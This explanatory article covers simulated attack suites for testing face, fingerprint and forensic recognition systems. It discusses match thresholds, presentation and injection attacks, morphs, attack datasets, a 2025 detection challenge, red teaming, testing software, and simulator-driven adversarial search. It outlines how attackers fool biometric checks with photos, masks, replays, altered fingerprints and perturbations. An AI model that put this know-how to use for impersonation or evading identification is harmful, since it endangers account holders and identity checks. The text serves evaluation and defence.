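# Simulated attack suites for testing biometric and forensic recognition systems

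## How recognition systems decide, and where they can be attacked

A biometric system automatically recognises people by their bodies or behaviour, usually by face, voice, iris or fingerprint, and more rarely by gait or typing rhythm. A forensic detector examines a photograph, recording or other trace and estimates whether it is authentic, altered or synthetic, or where it came from. Both have opponents who would benefit from a wrong answer, so the people who build, buy or certify these systems try to find out beforehand how well they withstand attacks. One way to do this is with a simulation suite, which consists of a set of attacks, a way of applying them to the system, and rules for scoring the outcome. The attacks a suite has to imitate depend on how the systems reach an answer and where an opponent can interfere.

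### A score and a threshold

Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), written for police officers, describes the usual chain. A sensor captures a sample, say an image of a face. Software extracts the distinctive features from it and turns them into a mathematical representation, the template. When a person first registers (enrols), the system stores this representation as the reference. Later it takes a fresh sample, the probe, and computes how similar the two are. In face recognition the features usually form a long list of numbers, a vector, and a common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

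s(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

Here f is the model that turns an image into a vector. The score approaches 1 as the directions of the two vectors get closer. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system treats every score at or above it as a match.

Verification compares a sample with a single record, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's live face with the photograph in the document. Unlocking a phone works the same way. In identification, the system searches a whole database. When police find a fingermark at a crime scene, the system compares it with every fingerprint on file and returns a list of candidates, each with a score. Europol notes that if the right person is on file, they typically score far above the other candidates.

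A forensic detector often has no second sample to compare. It gives the item a single score, such as an estimated probability that a voice recording is synthetic, and compares that score with a threshold to reach a verdict. To determine which camera or image generator produced a picture, the detector scores each possible source, which makes the task similar to identification. Many biometric systems also contain a detector that judges whether the sensor is facing an ordinary user (a bona fide presentation) or an attack such as a printed photograph, so an attacker has to satisfy two thresholds, one for the match score and one for the detector's score.

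Two errors can occur in a comparison. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that score below it. Suppose a tester runs twenty comparisons on a scale from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

- same person: 52, 61, 68, 74, 79, 83, 86, 90, 93, 97
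- different people: 8, 14, 19, 23, 30, 36, 41, 49, 57, 66

| Threshold | False matches | False match rate | False non-matches | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57, 66 | 20% | none | 0% |
| 60 | 66 | 10% | 52 | 10% |
| 70 | none | 0% | 52, 61, 68 | 30% |

Moving the threshold from 50 to 70 rejects both strangers, but also three of the ten rightful comparisons. No threshold brings both error rates to zero, because the two lists of scores overlap between 52 and 66. Better images or a better model can shrink the overlap, while moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

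The false match rate matters more in identification because each search involves many comparisons. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the database holds 10,000 people, and the comparisons are independent, about 9.5% of searches for someone who is not in the database will match at least one person in it (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000). In the police uses of face recognition that Europol describes, officers check the possible matches and treat them as leads.

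### Strangers who are not trying

To measure a false match rate, testers collect samples from many people and compare each person's with the others'. eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, calls the laboratory version of this test a technology evaluation, in which testers run algorithms against a reference database under controlled conditions. The people in such a database were not trying to impersonate anyone else.

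The field nevertheless called these comparisons "impostor trials" for a long time. The ISO vocabulary now prefers "non-mated comparison trials". The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies log-in devices, repeats the reason in its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025): the trials "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors". An early draft of those rules, from April 2017, had already replaced "active impostor attempt" with "zero-effort impostor attempt", which describes the test more accurately.

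A false match rate measures how often two different people, picked at random, score above the threshold. An attacker is not picked at random and need not present his own face. In the earlier example with the threshold at 70, no stranger gets in, but someone could hold a good photograph of the rightful user up to the camera. Because the photograph shows the right face, its score belongs with the upper list, perhaps around 80, and the comparison succeeds. Cutting the false match rate to one in a million would not change this, because that rate describes only strangers' scores. A model that works well in poor light and at odd angles may even be more likely to accept a poor copy. Only the attack detector can stop the photograph, and it needs its own tests and measures. One of these, IAPAR, is the share of impersonation attacks of one kind that the complete system accepts.

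An attacker can raise the chance of a false match without a copy of the victim's biometric. According to Europol, researchers have generated fingerprint images that match a large number of enrolled people by chance on systems of a type common in smartphones. The false match rate is an average over people's real fingers, whereas this attacker searches for an exceptional one. ISO/IEC's *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2025) lists limits in recognition performance among the vulnerabilities, along with synthetic "wolf" samples (made to match many people), false body parts and images, resemblance between blood relatives, and weak controls at enrolment. eu-LISA also lists robustness to attack separately from the two match rates.

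A low false match rate is still useful because it protects against a thief who tries his own face on a stolen phone, and such thieves are presumably more common than attackers with masks.

### Impersonation and concealment

Evasion is any deliberate attempt to make a recognition system give the wrong answer in use. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the framework standard better known as ISO/IEC 30107-1, distinguishes impostors, who intend to be recognised as someone else, from concealers, who intend not to be recognised as anyone the system knows. The 2016 edition further divides impostors into those who need to pass as one particular person and those who will settle for anybody on file, which is easier wherever the system searches a whole database.

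In access control, an impostor needs a false match. Someone who hides his identity will simply be refused entry, unless the operator has banned him and he is trying to enrol again under a new name. In a police watchlist search, a wanted person who conceals his identity is trying to cause a false non-match, so that the system fails to connect his face with his record. Impersonation is also possible there, since a false match can send officers after the wrong person, but a fugitive rarely needs to do this.

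Raising the threshold to keep impostors out makes it easier for concealers to avoid a match, so one threshold cannot guard against both. In the example above, three of the ten same-person comparisons already fail at a threshold of 70, even though no one is trying to avoid a match. Europol points out that some border systems check travellers against both their passport and a list of wanted persons. A fugitive travelling on a borrowed passport therefore needs a face that matches the passport photo but not the fugitive's own entry on the list.

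Real cases show both aims. In 2009, Japanese border officials dealt with several people who had returned despite deportation orders. According to Europol, some wore plastic film that mimicked another person's fingerprints, while others had paid an average of $9,000 for surgery that altered their own prints or swapped them between their left and right hands. The surgery only had to break the link to an existing record, not imitate another person. Europol says evaluators mostly take the impostor's point of view, although the concealer matters just as much in law enforcement.

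Part of the reason may be that deliberate concealment is hard to distinguish from unintended damage, since manual work and accidents also damage fingerprints. ISO/IEC states that attack detection cannot infer a person's intent, and that a system may be unable to tell an attack from a presentation that merely breaks the rules.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe impersonation as raising the similarity score with a chosen target, and concealment, which they call "dodging", as lowering the similarity score with oneself. Concealment leaves the attacker more options, because any vector far enough from his own reference will do, while impersonation requires a vector close to the target's reference.

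### The attack points in order

ISO/IEC 30107-1 contains a diagram of a biometric system, with numbered arrows marking where someone could attack it. The idea goes back to a 2001 paper by Ratha, Connell and Bolle. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft for a future standard, refers to nine points, while Europol, which takes its figure from the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-1, numbers eight. The table keeps Europol's numbering. It also draws on two overviews, *Security in biometric systems* (2020) and *Cybersecurity* (2022), for what attackers do at the inner points.

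| Point | Place | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Shows it a false or altered characteristic |
| 2 | Channel from sensor to feature extractor | Replaces the captured sample |
| 3 | Feature extractor | Makes it output chosen features, or miss the telling ones |
| 4 | Channel from extractor to comparator | Changes the features on the way |
| 5 | Comparator | Forces a high or low score |
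| 6 | Reference database | Reads, adds, changes or deletes templates |
| 7 | Channel from database to comparator | Changes the reference on the way |
| 8 | Channel carrying the result out | Overrides the outcome |

Presentation attacks, which use prints, screens, masks, patterned contact lenses or altered fingertips, occur at point 1. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only this point, on the assumption that the sensor works properly.

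Injection attacks occur at point 2, where the attacker replaces the sensor's sample with another before feature extraction begins. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the published European specification, places them at the same point. According to the ISO/IEC draft, an injection attack requires partial control over the capturing device, which is why the typical setting is a remote identity check where customers use their own phone or computer unsupervised. Most of these attackers are impostors targeting a specific victim.

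The word "replay" causes some confusion because sources use it for two different attacks. Europol uses it for playing a video of the victim on a screen in front of the camera, which is a presentation attack. *Cybersecurity* uses it for feeding such a video into the data stream behind the camera, which is an injection.

Adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that an attacker computes to make a model err, can enter at either point. Wang and colleagues distinguish digital perturbations, which act after capture, from physical ones, which act before it. A digital perturbation can touch every pixel, so the model receives x + δ, the original image plus a small computed change. A physical one, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, covers only part of the scene. Wang and colleagues write the resulting image as (1 − M) · x + M · p, where the mask M marks the area that the pattern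 p replaces. Against a live camera, a digital perturbation requires an injection, which is easy to overlook when a paper reports success on image files. Forensic detectors are more exposed because they usually receive a file, and whoever submits it already controls every pixel.

Attacks at points 3 to 8 require breaking into the computer system itself, for example with a Trojan. They can help an attacker avoid being recognized as well as impersonate someone else, since the system will not find the right match if the extractor misses the distinguishing features. The new ISO/IEC guidance on security evaluation leaves requirements for databases and communication channels to the general security assessment.

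Face morphs do not fit the diagram well. A morph is an image blended from two people's faces, which the attacker submits at enrolment, typically as a passport photograph. Europol counts morphs among the presentation attacks on faces. ISO/IEC excludes them from the series, though it adds that the methods for assessing detectors are similar. The exclusion seems more useful for designing tests, because the morph arrives by the regular route and is then stored in the document or database as the reference. The harm therefore appears at point 6 although nobody broke in there. Both people can then present their own undisguised faces, and an attack detector at the sensor has nothing to find. The attack depends on how samples are collected. Some countries let applicants bring a printed photograph, whereas passport offices take fingerprints live and on site.

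### What the attacker knows

A printed photograph can fool a recognition system even if the attacker knows nothing about the model behind the camera. Computed attacks need more knowledge, so evaluators classify attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the architecture, the parameters and the gradients, which show how each change to the input moves the score. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the architecture or the type of defence but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Wang and colleagues consider white-box access often unrealistic against deployed systems. They add that black-box attackers often compute the perturbation on a substitute model that they can inspect, and rely on it also working against the real one.

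## The parts of a simulation suite

Any simulation suite has six parts, although in a small one some of them may not be written down. Suppose a bank's app lets customers who have lost their password regain access with a selfie video, which it compares with a photograph on file. To find out how easily a stranger could get in with pictures of the customer from the internet, the bank's testers have to specify whom they are imitating (the threat model), collect suitable attacks (the library), turn them into individual attempts (the generator or search procedure), deliver those attempts to the app (the connection), decide what counts as success (the scoring rule) and keep a record (the log).

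### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's aim, knowledge, equipment and access. The bank's might describe an impostor who wants to enter one particular customer's account. He has a few public photographs of her, a laptop and a tablet. He knows nothing about the models in the app and cannot alter the software on the phone. The app locks after three failed tries.

Each clause of the threat model excludes some attacks. This attacker cannot alter the phone's software, so the test will contain no injection attacks, and even a perfect result would not show that the system resists them. Because customers reset their passwords on their own phones, the bank should write a separate threat model for injection. Writing down the assumptions before the test also makes it harder to dismiss a successful attack afterwards as unrealistic.

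### Building a library

Testers usually sort attacks into species, classes of attack instruments that share a production method, and they have to judge how finely to divide them. If all printed photographs form one species, the average can hide a weakness to one sort of paper. But each species will contain only a handful of attempts if every combination of printer and paper is its own species. According to Biometric Update's *‘Red Teaming’ approach to biometric spoof attack detection testing discussed by BixeLab*, a trade-press report on a 2021 workshop, Stewart Pope of the test laboratory BixeLab said that changing a mask's paper or how it is held can change how well a detector works.

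UniAttackData+ shows what a large library looks like. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, describe it as the largest public dataset to combine physical and digital attacks on faces. It extends UniAttackData, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, had built because researchers were treating the two kinds of attack as separate problems. The older set covered 1,800 people and 14 methods. The new one has 2,875 people, 54 methods and 18,250 videos of live faces, alongside these attacks:

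| Kind of attack | Methods | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Prints, cut-out photographs and screens | 11 | 15,000 |
| Transparent, plaster and resin masks | 3 | 40,950 |
| Face swaps, edited features and animated stills | 17 | 242,859 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 16 | 266,576 |
| Faces from generative models | 7 | 113,712 |

Each video has labels at three levels (for instance, physical, mask and resin), so a tester can report results for a broad or narrow group of attacks. This is useful because about 92% of the attacks are digital, so a detector that missed every mask could still have a low error rate across the whole suite.

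Testers can film attacks with volunteers, reuse other people's recordings, or generate attacks by computer, either by altering real images or by rendering faces from three-dimensional models. Liu and colleagues took their live faces and physical attacks from three existing datasets and made the digital attacks from the live faces. If one team filmed all the attacks in a merged dataset and another filmed the live faces, a detector can score well by recognising the room, the camera or the people, a problem that Liu and colleagues point out in earlier collections.

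Their remedy was to apply every method to every person, so that a face alone would reveal nothing. The counts contradict this for the physical attacks. Eleven flat attacks on each of 2,875 people would need at least 31,625 videos, and the library has 15,000. That total fits six cut-outs for each of the 1,000 people from the CASIA-SURF dataset and five prints or screen replays for each of the 1,800 from CeFA. All the masks come from the remaining source dataset, HiFiMask, which has only 75 people. A detector could therefore still learn to associate a type of physical attack with where it was filmed.

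Demographic balance has the same problem. CeFA contains 600 people from each of three groups, which Liu and colleagues call African, East Asian and Central Asian, but the masks were filmed with 75 other people, so that balance cannot carry over to them. Balance also helps little unless testers report each group's results separately. If a detector wrongly rejects 2% of the 900 users from one group and 12% of the 100 users from another, its overall rate is 3%. With 500 users from each group, the overall rate would be 7%, which still matches neither group's rate. Testing more people from the smaller group does, however, give a more reliable estimate of that group's own rate.

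Finally, a library needs attacks that the developer has not seen, since a detector trained on the test attacks may have memorised them. Liu and colleagues divide the material in several ways. Protocol 1 reserves some people for the test but trains the detector on every attack method. Protocol 2 divides the methods, training detectors on seven face-swapping programs and testing them on four others. Protocol 3 withholds whole types of attack, training detectors on flat physical attacks, edited faces and adversarial perturbations, and testing them on masks and generated faces.

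### The 2025 UniAttackData challenge

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *UniAttackData+* that 137 teams entered the contest they held using the library under Protocol 3, and 12 reached the final. The previous year's contest, on the smaller dataset, drew 133 teams and had 13 finalists (*Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge*, 2024).

From 20 May to 13 June 2025, teams trained on labelled videos and submitted answers for a validation set, while a public leaderboard showed their progress. They then received the validation labels and an unlabelled test set, and had until 28 June to submit answers for the test set. The organisers reran the finalists' code to confirm the results. They ranked teams by the average of two error rates: APCER, the share of attacks accepted as bona fide, and BPCER, the share of bona fide presentations rejected as attacks. Each detector's threshold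 was set where the two error rates were equal on the validation data.

The winning team, Facevengers, had an average error of 0.144%, ahead of TeleAI with 0.178% and AKLab with 0.53%. The next four finalists ranged from 2.10% to 11.07%, and the remaining five from 25.22% to 32.81%. All had the same training videos and test, so the spread gives some indication of how much detectors differ in handling new attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute the leaders' results to their use of large pretrained image models, which the teams adjusted slightly.

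The low figures at the top need some care because part of the supposedly unseen material was familiar to TeleAI's detector. TeleAI made extra training images with three face generators, PuLID, ConsistentID and InstantID, and Liu and colleagues name the same three among the generators in the library. Familiarity was not enough to win, since FaceGuardians also trained on images from two of the library's generators and came sixth with 8.11%. But TeleAI's case shows that organisers who want to withhold an attack have to withhold the method used to make it as well as the labels.

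AKLab placed all the test images on a map of their features, found the region where 13 known live faces from the validation set lay, and labelled the 100 nearest test images as live. This method needs the whole test set at once, whereas the bank's app checks one customer at a time. The contest also seems to have used a smaller test set than the full protocol, which has 3,600 live videos. With that many, labelling only 100 as live would have meant rejecting at least 97% of the live faces.

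An organiser can better prevent both kinds of adaptation by running the models on data that competitors never receive. *AITE*, a testing programme that the US standards institute NIST opened in July 2026, does this in a closed environment. However, its tasks concern image analysis in fields such as genomics and involve no attackers.

### From library to target

A fixed library contains finished samples. A generator makes new ones from a recipe, and a search procedure uses the target's responses to choose what to try next. For the bank, suppose the testers recruit ten volunteers to play the customers and enrol in a test version of the app. A program animates a photograph of each volunteer, and the testers show the resulting videos on a tablet under 24 combinations of distance, screen brightness and room light. That makes 240 attempts, all planned in advance.

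The testers play the videos on a tablet held up to a phone that is running the app. Sending the video files directly to the attack detector would be much faster, but it would leave out the tablet's screen and the phone's camera, which produce the colour distortion, reflections and interference patterns that detectors often use to identify a replay.

The connection also determines what information the system returns. An ordinary customer sees only whether the app has let her in, but the test version might show testers both internal scores to help them understand a failure. If a search procedure uses those scores, however, the simulated attacker has more information than the threat model allows.

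### One component or the whole system

Suppose the attack detector accepts 18 of the 240 invented attempts as bona fide. Its APCER for this species is then 7.5%. The app passes those 18 videos to the matcher, which accepts 11 of them as the enrolled customer. The complete system has admitted the impostor in 11 of 240 attempts, so its IAPAR is 4.6%.

The other seven attempts got past the detector but still failed. This can happen because the conditions that hide an attack may also make the likeness worse. For example, a dim screen in a dim room shows fewer reflections but also less of the face.

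Testing the two components separately would not show how often a video gets past both. If the matcher accepts 75% of the 240 videos and 7.5% fool the detector, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 5.6% for the whole system, assuming the components fail independently. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the videos that fool the detector are also the poorest likenesses, to 7.5%, if they are all good likenesses.

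Component tests are still worth running because they need fewer resources and show which part needs repair. The seven failed attempts still matter because a new matcher that handles poor light better might accept them, even with the same detector. For a concealer in front of a watchlist camera, the same failure to match would count as a success.

Ma and colleagues' contest tested only detectors, without a matcher, so a bank cannot infer from the winner's 0.144% how often a mask or a generated face would give an attacker access to somebody's account.

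### The scoring rule and the log

The bank's testers also have to decide whether to measure success per attempt or per session. The IAPAR above counts single attempts, but the threat model allows the attacker three per session. If the attempts were independent, he would get in during about 13% of sessions (1 − (1 − 11/240)³). In practice, the same video in the same room will probably fail again for the same reason, while an attacker who changes something between attempts may do better. Testing whole sessions is therefore safer than calculating their success rate from single attempts. The testers should also set a rule for counting attempts in which the camera never finds a face, because dropping them raises the success rate.

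Developers also pay attention to scoring rules. In the 2025 challenge, the tenth-placed team, asakatsu2025, included both error rates in its model's training loss and gave four times as much weight to rejecting live faces as to accepting attacks.

For each attempt, the log should contain enough for someone else to repeat it. Here is how one of the bank's seven near misses might appear:

| Field | Entry for attempt 131 |
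|---|---|
| Target | App version 5.2, test build, default settings |
| Threat model | Impostor with public photographs, no access to models or phone software |
| Attack | Screen replay on a tablet, animated photograph of volunteer 6 |
| Conditions | Dim screen, dim room, first try |
| Attack detector | Score 0.41, accepted (rejects at 0.50 and above) |
| Matcher | Score 64, rejected (accepts at 70 and above) |
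| Result | Access refused |

Testers record the version number because a later update may change the result even if the attack stays the same. Keeping the two scores separate lets them see where the attempt failed and by how much, which "refused" alone would not show.

### Red teaming

A fixed test set applies the same attacks to every product, so buyers can compare the results. But real attackers examine a product before choosing their attacks, which a fixed set can't reflect. In red teaming, an independent group does the same. Ted Dunstone of BixeLab compared red teaming to penetration testing, in which a company pays outsiders to try to break into its computers.

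A red team testing the bank's app might start with attempt 131, in which dim light got the video past the detector and the match score fell only six points short. The team would then look for a clearer photograph of the customer and try again in the same light. A planned grid that varied the lighting but used one photograph per person would not include this second attempt. BixeLab speakers gave a similar example at the workshop that Biometric Update covered, saying that a picture that is both overexposed and curved may get through even when pictures with only one of those features fail.

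BixeLab's version of the method also covers the steps around the biometric check, including document forgery and the quality of the stored photograph. The bank's red team might find that an attacker doesn't need to fool the camera if they can get the stored photograph replaced by calling the help desk. Red teams can report the standard error rates and outcomes specific to the client, such as the number of accounts they accessed.

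How much a red team finds depends on its skill and the time it has. If a team fails to get in, the system may be strong or the team may have missed a weakness, and products tested by different teams are hard to compare. BixeLab sells this kind of test, but the workshop report gives no success rates that would show how much more it finds than a standard test. A sensible compromise is to add the attacks the red team discovers to the fixed library so that testers can repeat them on every later version, although the developer will then know about them.

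### Software for running the tests

Testing every combination by hand soon becomes unmanageable. Ten attacks, five defences, four models and three datasets make 600 experiments. *Motivation*, a page in NIST's documentation for the test platform Dioptra, gives this as a reason for building the software.

Dioptra organises experiments, which users assemble from interchangeable modules. It saves a snapshot of the materials and a full history of the runs, which provides much of the log. It stayed in a preliminary state from 2022 until July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, and had reached version 1.1.0 by May 2026. NIST's *Dioptra* lists red teaming among the intended uses. The platform can check who a user is, but controls over what each user may see are still "coming soon", so testers who share a server with developers would need another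 way to keep unseen attacks hidden from them.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) supplies the attacks. It began at IBM Research, and the LF AI & Data Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home* now lists it as a graduated project. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences for images, audio, video and other data, and dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed that version as the newest in June 2026. In May 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* described a security flaw in an ART component that loads model files without restricting their contents. Evaluators often receive models from strangers, so they should open them only on an isolated machine.

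Armory came out of GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to protect AI models against deception. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* criticises existing evaluations for using simplistic measures that may have little to do with security, and calls for scenario-based tests. DARPA released the programme's tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). In Armory, a configuration file specifies the scenario, the model, the attack and the defence. Its developers built the attacks and defences on ART's standard forms so that users can swap one attack or defence for another, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*.

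The original Armory is no longer in development. Its last change was in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and its developers now direct users to a successor, which Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes as a version for general use. The successor records all parameters and measurements automatically (Two Six Labs, 2023). It also seems to have stalled, since piwheels' *armory-library* page, last updated in October 2025, listed no release after June 2024. Part of the work continues in a US defence testing programme, whose tool HEART offers a selection of ART's methods with guides and a simple interface, according to JATIC's *Introduction to HEART*.

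These are all general machine learning tools. The bank could use ART to compute adversarial perturbations and Dioptra to track the scores, but a person would still have to hold a tablet up to a phone in a dim room 240 times.

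## Simulating faces and scenes by computer

Computer graphics can replace some of this manual work. A simulator builds a face from a list of numbers, renders it and passes the image to the recognition model, so a tester can turn the head by one degree and leave everything else unchanged. The main weakness is the simulation gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in real use.

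### From numbers to a picture

Most face simulators start from a 3D morphable model. Its makers scan many heads and align the scans so that the tip of the nose, for example, is always the same numbered point. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main ways in which the scanned faces differ. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction*, write a new face as:

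V = μ + β₁ψ₁ + β₂ψ₂ + … + βₙψₙ

V contains the positions of all the surface points, and μ is the average face. Each ψ is one direction in which faces vary, and each β sets how far this face departs from the average in that direction. In FLAME, a widely used model built from 3,800 scans, the first two β values roughly control the height and width of the face. A similar sum produces the colour and texture of the skin, and other numbers control the expression, the jaw and the angle of the head.

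The shape and texture numbers together determine who the simulated person is. The tester also chooses the camera position and lighting, and a program called a renderer works out the colour of each pixel. If the tester changes only the pose, expression or lighting, the resulting pictures all show the same person, and the recognition model should match any two of them.

The formula can only recombine the faces its makers scanned. The Basel Face Model, the first such model open to the public, is based on scans of 200 people. Shilova and colleagues compared real scans with reconstructions from several morphable models, using surface curvature because it matched human judgement better than the usual distance measures. They found that errors varied systematically with age, and preliminary evidence that they also differed by gender and ethnicity. A tester who wants to know how a system treats older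 people may therefore be using faces that represent age inaccurately.

### Searching for faces that fail

Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, used a simulator to look for failures that a fixed test set might miss. They combined FLAME's head shapes with skin textures from the Basel model, rendered two pictures of each simulated person, and tested whether a face recognition network matched them. Because both pictures always showed the same person, every failure was a false non-match.

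An ordinary test estimates the average loss over many faces, where the loss is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. Ruiz and colleagues wanted the worst case instead:

max over ρ in C of E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from q(x, y | ρ)

Here ρ is the full list of simulator settings, C is the range they may take, and q is the simulator, which turns the settings into images x with a correct answer y. The network is f, the loss is L, and E stands for the average over images rendered with those settings. Finding the true maximum would be very hard, so the search accepts any ρ whose loss crosses the threshold for a wrong answer. It runs as follows:

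1. Draw K settings at random from a bell curve around a current centre.
2. Render a pair of images for each setting and compute the loss.
3. Stop if any pair fails to match.
4. Otherwise move the centre towards the settings that came closest to failure, and start again.

The fourth step is a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that needs only the scores and no access to the inner workings of the simulator. It moves the centre, ω, in the direction

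(1/K) Σₖ ∇ log π(ρₖ) · (R(ρₖ) − b)

where π is the bell curve, R is the reward for a setting and b is a baseline. Settings that beat the baseline pull the centre towards them, and the others push it away. (The paper defines the reward as the negative of the loss, which would steer the search towards easy faces. This is presumably a slip in the write-up.)

In the first experiment, the search controlled 15 shape parameters and 15 texture parameters, and each pair consisted of a frontal and a profile view. The network had scored 99.1% on LFW, a standard set of real photographs, and it scored 99% on 100 randomly drawn simulated people. Ruiz and colleagues then ran the search 100 times, with up to 200 iterations each, and reported an accuracy of 36%.

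The second experiment covered four networks and had 62 parameters: 30 for shape, 30 for texture, and the yaw (left or right) and pitch (up or down) of the head. The comparison included Gaussian sampling and a simpler search called random optimisation, as well as uniform sampling, in which every value in the range is equally likely.

| Network | Uniform sampling | Gaussian sampling | Random optimisation | Policy-gradient search |
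|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93% | 49% |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86% | 57% |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 73% | 34% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 58% |

These networks were trained on fewer than half a million photographs, and the results are weak evidence about current products. The method is still worth examining because any later suite that searches a simulator will have the same problems.

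### What the percentages count

The table's columns have different denominators. In the two sampling columns, 99.9% means about one face pair in 1,000 failed. In the two search columns, 49% means 51 of 100 searches found a failure, with up to 200 tries per search. It does not mean the network misjudged half of the simulated faces.

The difference is large enough to change the conclusion. In the first experiment, one of 100 random pairs failed. If the true rate is 1%, 200 random draws would include at least one failure 87% of the time (1 − 0.99^200), compared with 64% for the search. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives 18% for random draws, compared with 51% for the search. Both estimates for random draws are very uncertain because each is based on a single failure.

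The paper's claim about efficiency rests on the same single failure. For the first network in the table, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, or one in 247, while uniform sampling found one in 1,000. Ruiz and colleagues call this 400% more efficient, although four times as efficient is 300% more. If uniform sampling had found four failures instead of one, the advantage would have disappeared. The network's accuracy under Gaussian sampling was 99.3%, which implies about seven failures in 1,000, or one in 143, a higher rate than the search achieved. Gaussian sampling drew more extreme faces because its standard deviation was half the width of each parameter's range. The search may also have examined more faces than its iteration count suggests, because each iteration draws K settings and K may be greater than one.

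Random optimisation is a fairer comparison, assuming its 100 runs had the same limit of 200 iterations. The policy-gradient search beat it on all four networks, so learning from earlier scores seems to help. The search often got stuck at the edge of the permitted range. If the 49 unsuccessful runs each used all 200 iterations, the 51 successful ones needed only about 55 on average. In that case, stopping stalled runs earlier would probably have made the method more efficient.

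Another objection is that the search alters the skull and skin of a simulated person who is cooperating, whereas a real fugitive can turn his head away from a camera but cannot choose the shape of his skull. The experiment therefore finds cooperative people whom the network fails to recognise. This is useful to know, since someone with such a face might be refused at a gate or pass a watchlist camera unrecognised without trying. To simulate concealment, the tester would have to fix the identity and search only over things an attacker controls, such as pose and expression. Simulating impersonation would require comparing pairs of different people and searching for high match scores.

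### Regions of failure

A single failure might depend on one exact combination of parameter values, so Ruiz and colleagues also tried to map the area around it. Their method works like the paint-bucket tool in drawing software, which spreads colour from one pixel to its neighbours. It lays a grid over the parameters, starts from a known failure and tests the adjacent grid points. With n parameters, each point has 2n neighbours, one step up and one step down in each parameter. If a neighbour also fails, the method adds it to the region and then tests that point's untested neighbours. The search ends when the network recognises the faces at all the grid points surrounding the region.

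An operator could use such a map to see where not to trust the system. It would also show the size of a weakness, which matters more than whether the failures connect. A small change to a face usually changes the score only slightly, so if a face fails by scoring well below the threshold, very similar faces will almost always fail too.

The published maps cover only two parameters, the first for shape and the first for texture, with a neutral frontal view and an open-jawed profile. On these maps only one of the four networks had a region of failure, and MobileNet stayed far above the threshold everywhere. But the 62-parameter search made MobileNet fail in 42 of 100 runs, so a two-parameter map without failures gives little assurance about the other dimensions. Mapping more parameters quickly becomes impossible, because with ten grid values per parameter, two parameters give 100 points and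 62 give 10^62. The flood fill visits only the region of failure and its border, but even those may be far too large.

The failures shared some features, including long noses, tucked-in jaws, left-right asymmetry, and very pale or very dark skin. Some shape parameters change the jaw or the back of the head in ways that are clear in profile but barely visible from the front, which may be why the network could not connect the two views. The skin colours are harder to interpret, because the problem with dark skin may lie in the network or in how a texture model based on 200 people renders it.

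### The simulation gap

Ruiz and colleagues state the condition under which a simulated failure would tell us something about real faces:

P(|L(xₛ, yₛ) − L(xᵣ, yᵣ)| < ε) > θ

The pair (xₛ, yₛ) comes from the simulator with settings ρ, and (xᵣ, yᵣ) is a real photograph taken under the matching real conditions, together with its correct answer. The tolerance ε is small and the probability θ is close to 1. This means a simulated image and its real counterpart should nearly always be about equally hard for the network.

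To check this, a tester needs the real counterpart of a simulated face. Finding one with the same head angle is easy enough, because software can estimate the angle from a photograph. Matching the shape and texture of the face is close to impossible, as Ruiz and colleagues admit, because a collection of real faces would have to be enormous to include a near match for any given simulated one. Their most striking results vary shape and texture, so the condition remains unverified for the results that rely on it most.

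A search makes the problem worse. Suppose 990 of 1,000 simulated faces are as hard as their real counterparts and the simulator makes the other ten much too hard. Random sampling will rarely draw one of the ten. A search for the highest loss will tend to select them, because an error in the simulator raises the loss just as a real weakness would. The condition therefore has to hold for the faces the search selects, which is not guaranteed even if it holds for most simulated faces.

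A known theorem on transferring results between two kinds of data limits how far average errors can differ:

real error < simulated error + distance between the two kinds of image + disagreement about the correct answers

If the simulated error is 1%, the distance 5% and the disagreement zero, the real error is below 6%. The system could still reject one person in 1,000 every time, because that would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average error. The bound also doesn't show that any particular simulated failure occurs in reality. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that it concers overall risk, whereas they are interested in individual examples. The bound may also be uninformative here, because the distance term is large whenever simulated and real images are easy to tell apart, and a rendered head is usually easy to distinguish from a photograph.

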